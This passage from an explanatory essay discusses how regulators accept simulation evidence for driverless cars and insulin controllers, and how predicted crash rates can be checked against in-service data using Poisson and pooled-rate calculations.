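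The draft's approach to simulation is much like the EU's. Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists the draft's requirements: the scope, limits, assumptions and uncertainties of each toolchain, estimates of numerical error, and an explanation for every discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft required quality in proportion to the risk, without setting a level of realism or a threshold for accuracy. London works for a company that sells driving simulators, but this reading fits the official record. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, added a separate paragraph requiring manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and limits.

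The UN rules go further than Part 4 on how the different kinds of test fit together. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, whose product measures test coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. Assessors must check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough of the conditions the vehicle is built for. The manufacturer must state the method, metrics and targets it uses to judge whether coverage is reasonable.

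Coverage is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't measure risk. A test programme can include ten runs of every listed combination of road, weather and traffic and still miss a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs of one of them. A coverage score can also be calculated without knowing how often each combination occurs, whereas the estimators in this section need those frequencies. A manufacturer could therefore meet its coverage target, and comply with the quoted paragraphs of the rules, without having any estimate of p.

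Much will depend on the guidance assessors use to interpret the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the experts revised it in September 2026 and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises a working version, which covers simulation credibility and indicators for monitoring safety after launch but adds no requirements. In April the European Commission proposed wording, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, that would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually if the toolchain can handle them. If assessors applied this carelessly, they would be checking the simulator's results with the same simulator.

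A separate UN workshop discussed whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in vehicle rules generally, with a British and European proposal based on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists the issues the workshop left unresolved. They include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, which would need numerical values in a combined safety estimate.

### Simulated patients for insulin controllers

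Medicine has an older example of a regulator accepting a simulator, and it shows how much the case for accepting one depends on the question it is used to answer. People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. An automatic controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets an insulin pump's dose. If it gives too much, the patient's blood sugar can fall far enough to cause unconsciousness or death.

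In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing controllers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator. It has 300 simulated patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and models the errors of particular glucose sensors and how insulin pumps deliver doses. The test loop is the same as for a car. The sensor model outputs a glucose level, which may be wrong, the real control algorithm calculates a dose, and the simulated body responds.

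The evidence was about how bodies respond to meals and insulin. The simulator's equations came from detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes, and the researchers adapted these equations to type 1 diabetes. They then showed that the simulated patients varied as widely as real ones in the important characteristics and that their glucose rose and fell realistically after meals.

The FDA used the simulator to judge whether a controller had done well enough to try on a few people under medical supervision, not whether it was safe to sell. For that purpose, the simulator had to be a better test than an animal trial. Animals are a poor model of a child with diabetes, and a laboratory can't test every version of an algorithm on hundreds of them. If the simulator was too optimistic, trial staff could see a patient's blood sugar falling and step in. The estimate of safety for ordinary use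 would come from the human trials and what happened afterwards.

An approval authority for driverless cars uses simulation close to the final decision. When the car first meets a situation that the simulator got wrong, there may be no human ready to intervene.

The 2008 version of the diabetes simulator was also weak in the dangerous region, as it did not describe low blood sugar well. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014), by Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, describes a later version in which the body's response to insulin grows stronger as glucose falls below normal. That version also adds glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. The stronger insulin response makes low blood sugar more likely in the simulation, so a controller that looked safe in the old version could look less safe in the new one.

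The same group compared the new version with a clinical trial of 24 patients and found that it could reproduce their glucose traces. This is one of the few published checks of an accepted safety simulator against later results in people, but it covers only the ordinary course of blood sugar over a meal or two. Even if none of the 24 patients had a dangerous episode, the true chance of one could still be as high as 12% per patient.

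### Checking the prediction in service

Once the machines are in use, a manufacturer can compare the predicted rate with the observed rate. The EU regulation requires a similar check every year, when the manufacturer must show the authority that granted the approval that safety performance in use is consistent with what was assessed before launch. The manufacturer must also report without delay any collision that causes injury or serious damage.

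If the predicted rate is λ and the fleet has driven for T hours, the actual number of events should follow a Poisson distribution with mean λT. This is difficult to check because the fleet is small. The EU still limits each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year, except for automated parking. If 1,500 vehicles each run for 3,000 hours in the first year, they cover 4.5 million hours. At a predicted rate of 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, the European example figure, the expected number of fatal crashes in that year is 0.45.

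Three or more fatal crashes would be clear evidence against the prediction, because it would give that many only about 1% of the time. Here is how often a year's data would reveal a prediction that was wrong:

| True rate compared with prediction | Expected fatal crashes | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.45 | 1% |
| Twice as high | 0.9 | 6% |
| Five times as high | 2.25 | 39% |
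| Ten times as high | 4.5 | 83% |

Even if a car model killed twice as many people as its manufacturer predicted, the first annual report would almost certainly still list "no inconsistencies". That result is very weak evidence for the prediction unless the fleet was large enough for such an error to show up.

Counting more common events tests a prediction much faster. If the same manufacturer predicted one emergency manoeuvre per 1,000 hours, it would expect 4,500 in the first year, give or take about 67, so even a 5% excess would stand out. The EU's annual report already includes such near misses, and the manufacturer could also check each input to its prediction separately. If it assumed two stopped vehicles an hour but the cars kept meeting four, the error would be clear within days.

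Near misses observed after launch can test the simulator's predictions only if the manufacturer wrote those predictions down, with their uncertainty, before launch. Otherwise the manufacturer could too easily adjust the simulator until it agrees with the data and then report the agreement. Even a correct prediction of near misses doesn't confirm the last step from near miss to crash, for the same reasons that extrapolation from near misses can fail.

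Little of the published record on driverless cars tests whether simulations predicted crash rates on the road. Kusano and colleagues (2025), for example, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads. This comparison is strong evidence on the more common kinds of crash, and arguably more useful to the public than a test of Waymo's simulator, but it doesn't show whether the company's simulations had predicted those rates. The distance is also only about a fifth of the RAND researchers' 275 million miles.

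When service data and a simulated prediction disagree, the manufacturer has to decide how much each should count. A common approach treats the prediction as if it were earlier experience, worth k₀ events in T₀ hours. After k events in T hours of real service, the combined estimate is:

rate = (k₀ + k) / (T₀ + T)

Suppose the simulator predicts 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, but the fleet has five fatal crashes in its first 4.5 million hours, about 11 times as many as predicted. If the engineers found 100 simulated crashes, they might count the prediction as 100 events in a billion hours. The five real crashes then raise the combined estimate only slightly, to 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the engineers instead count the prediction as one event in 10 million hours, the combined estimate rises to 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

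The first choice is wrong because it weights the prediction by the number of simulated crashes, which determines only the sampling error. If the simulator may be off by a factor of ten, its prediction should count for about as much as one real event, perhaps less. There were five fatal crashes where 0.45 were expected, which would happen about once in 10,000 times if the prediction were right. The engineers should find out what the simulator left out instead of averaging.
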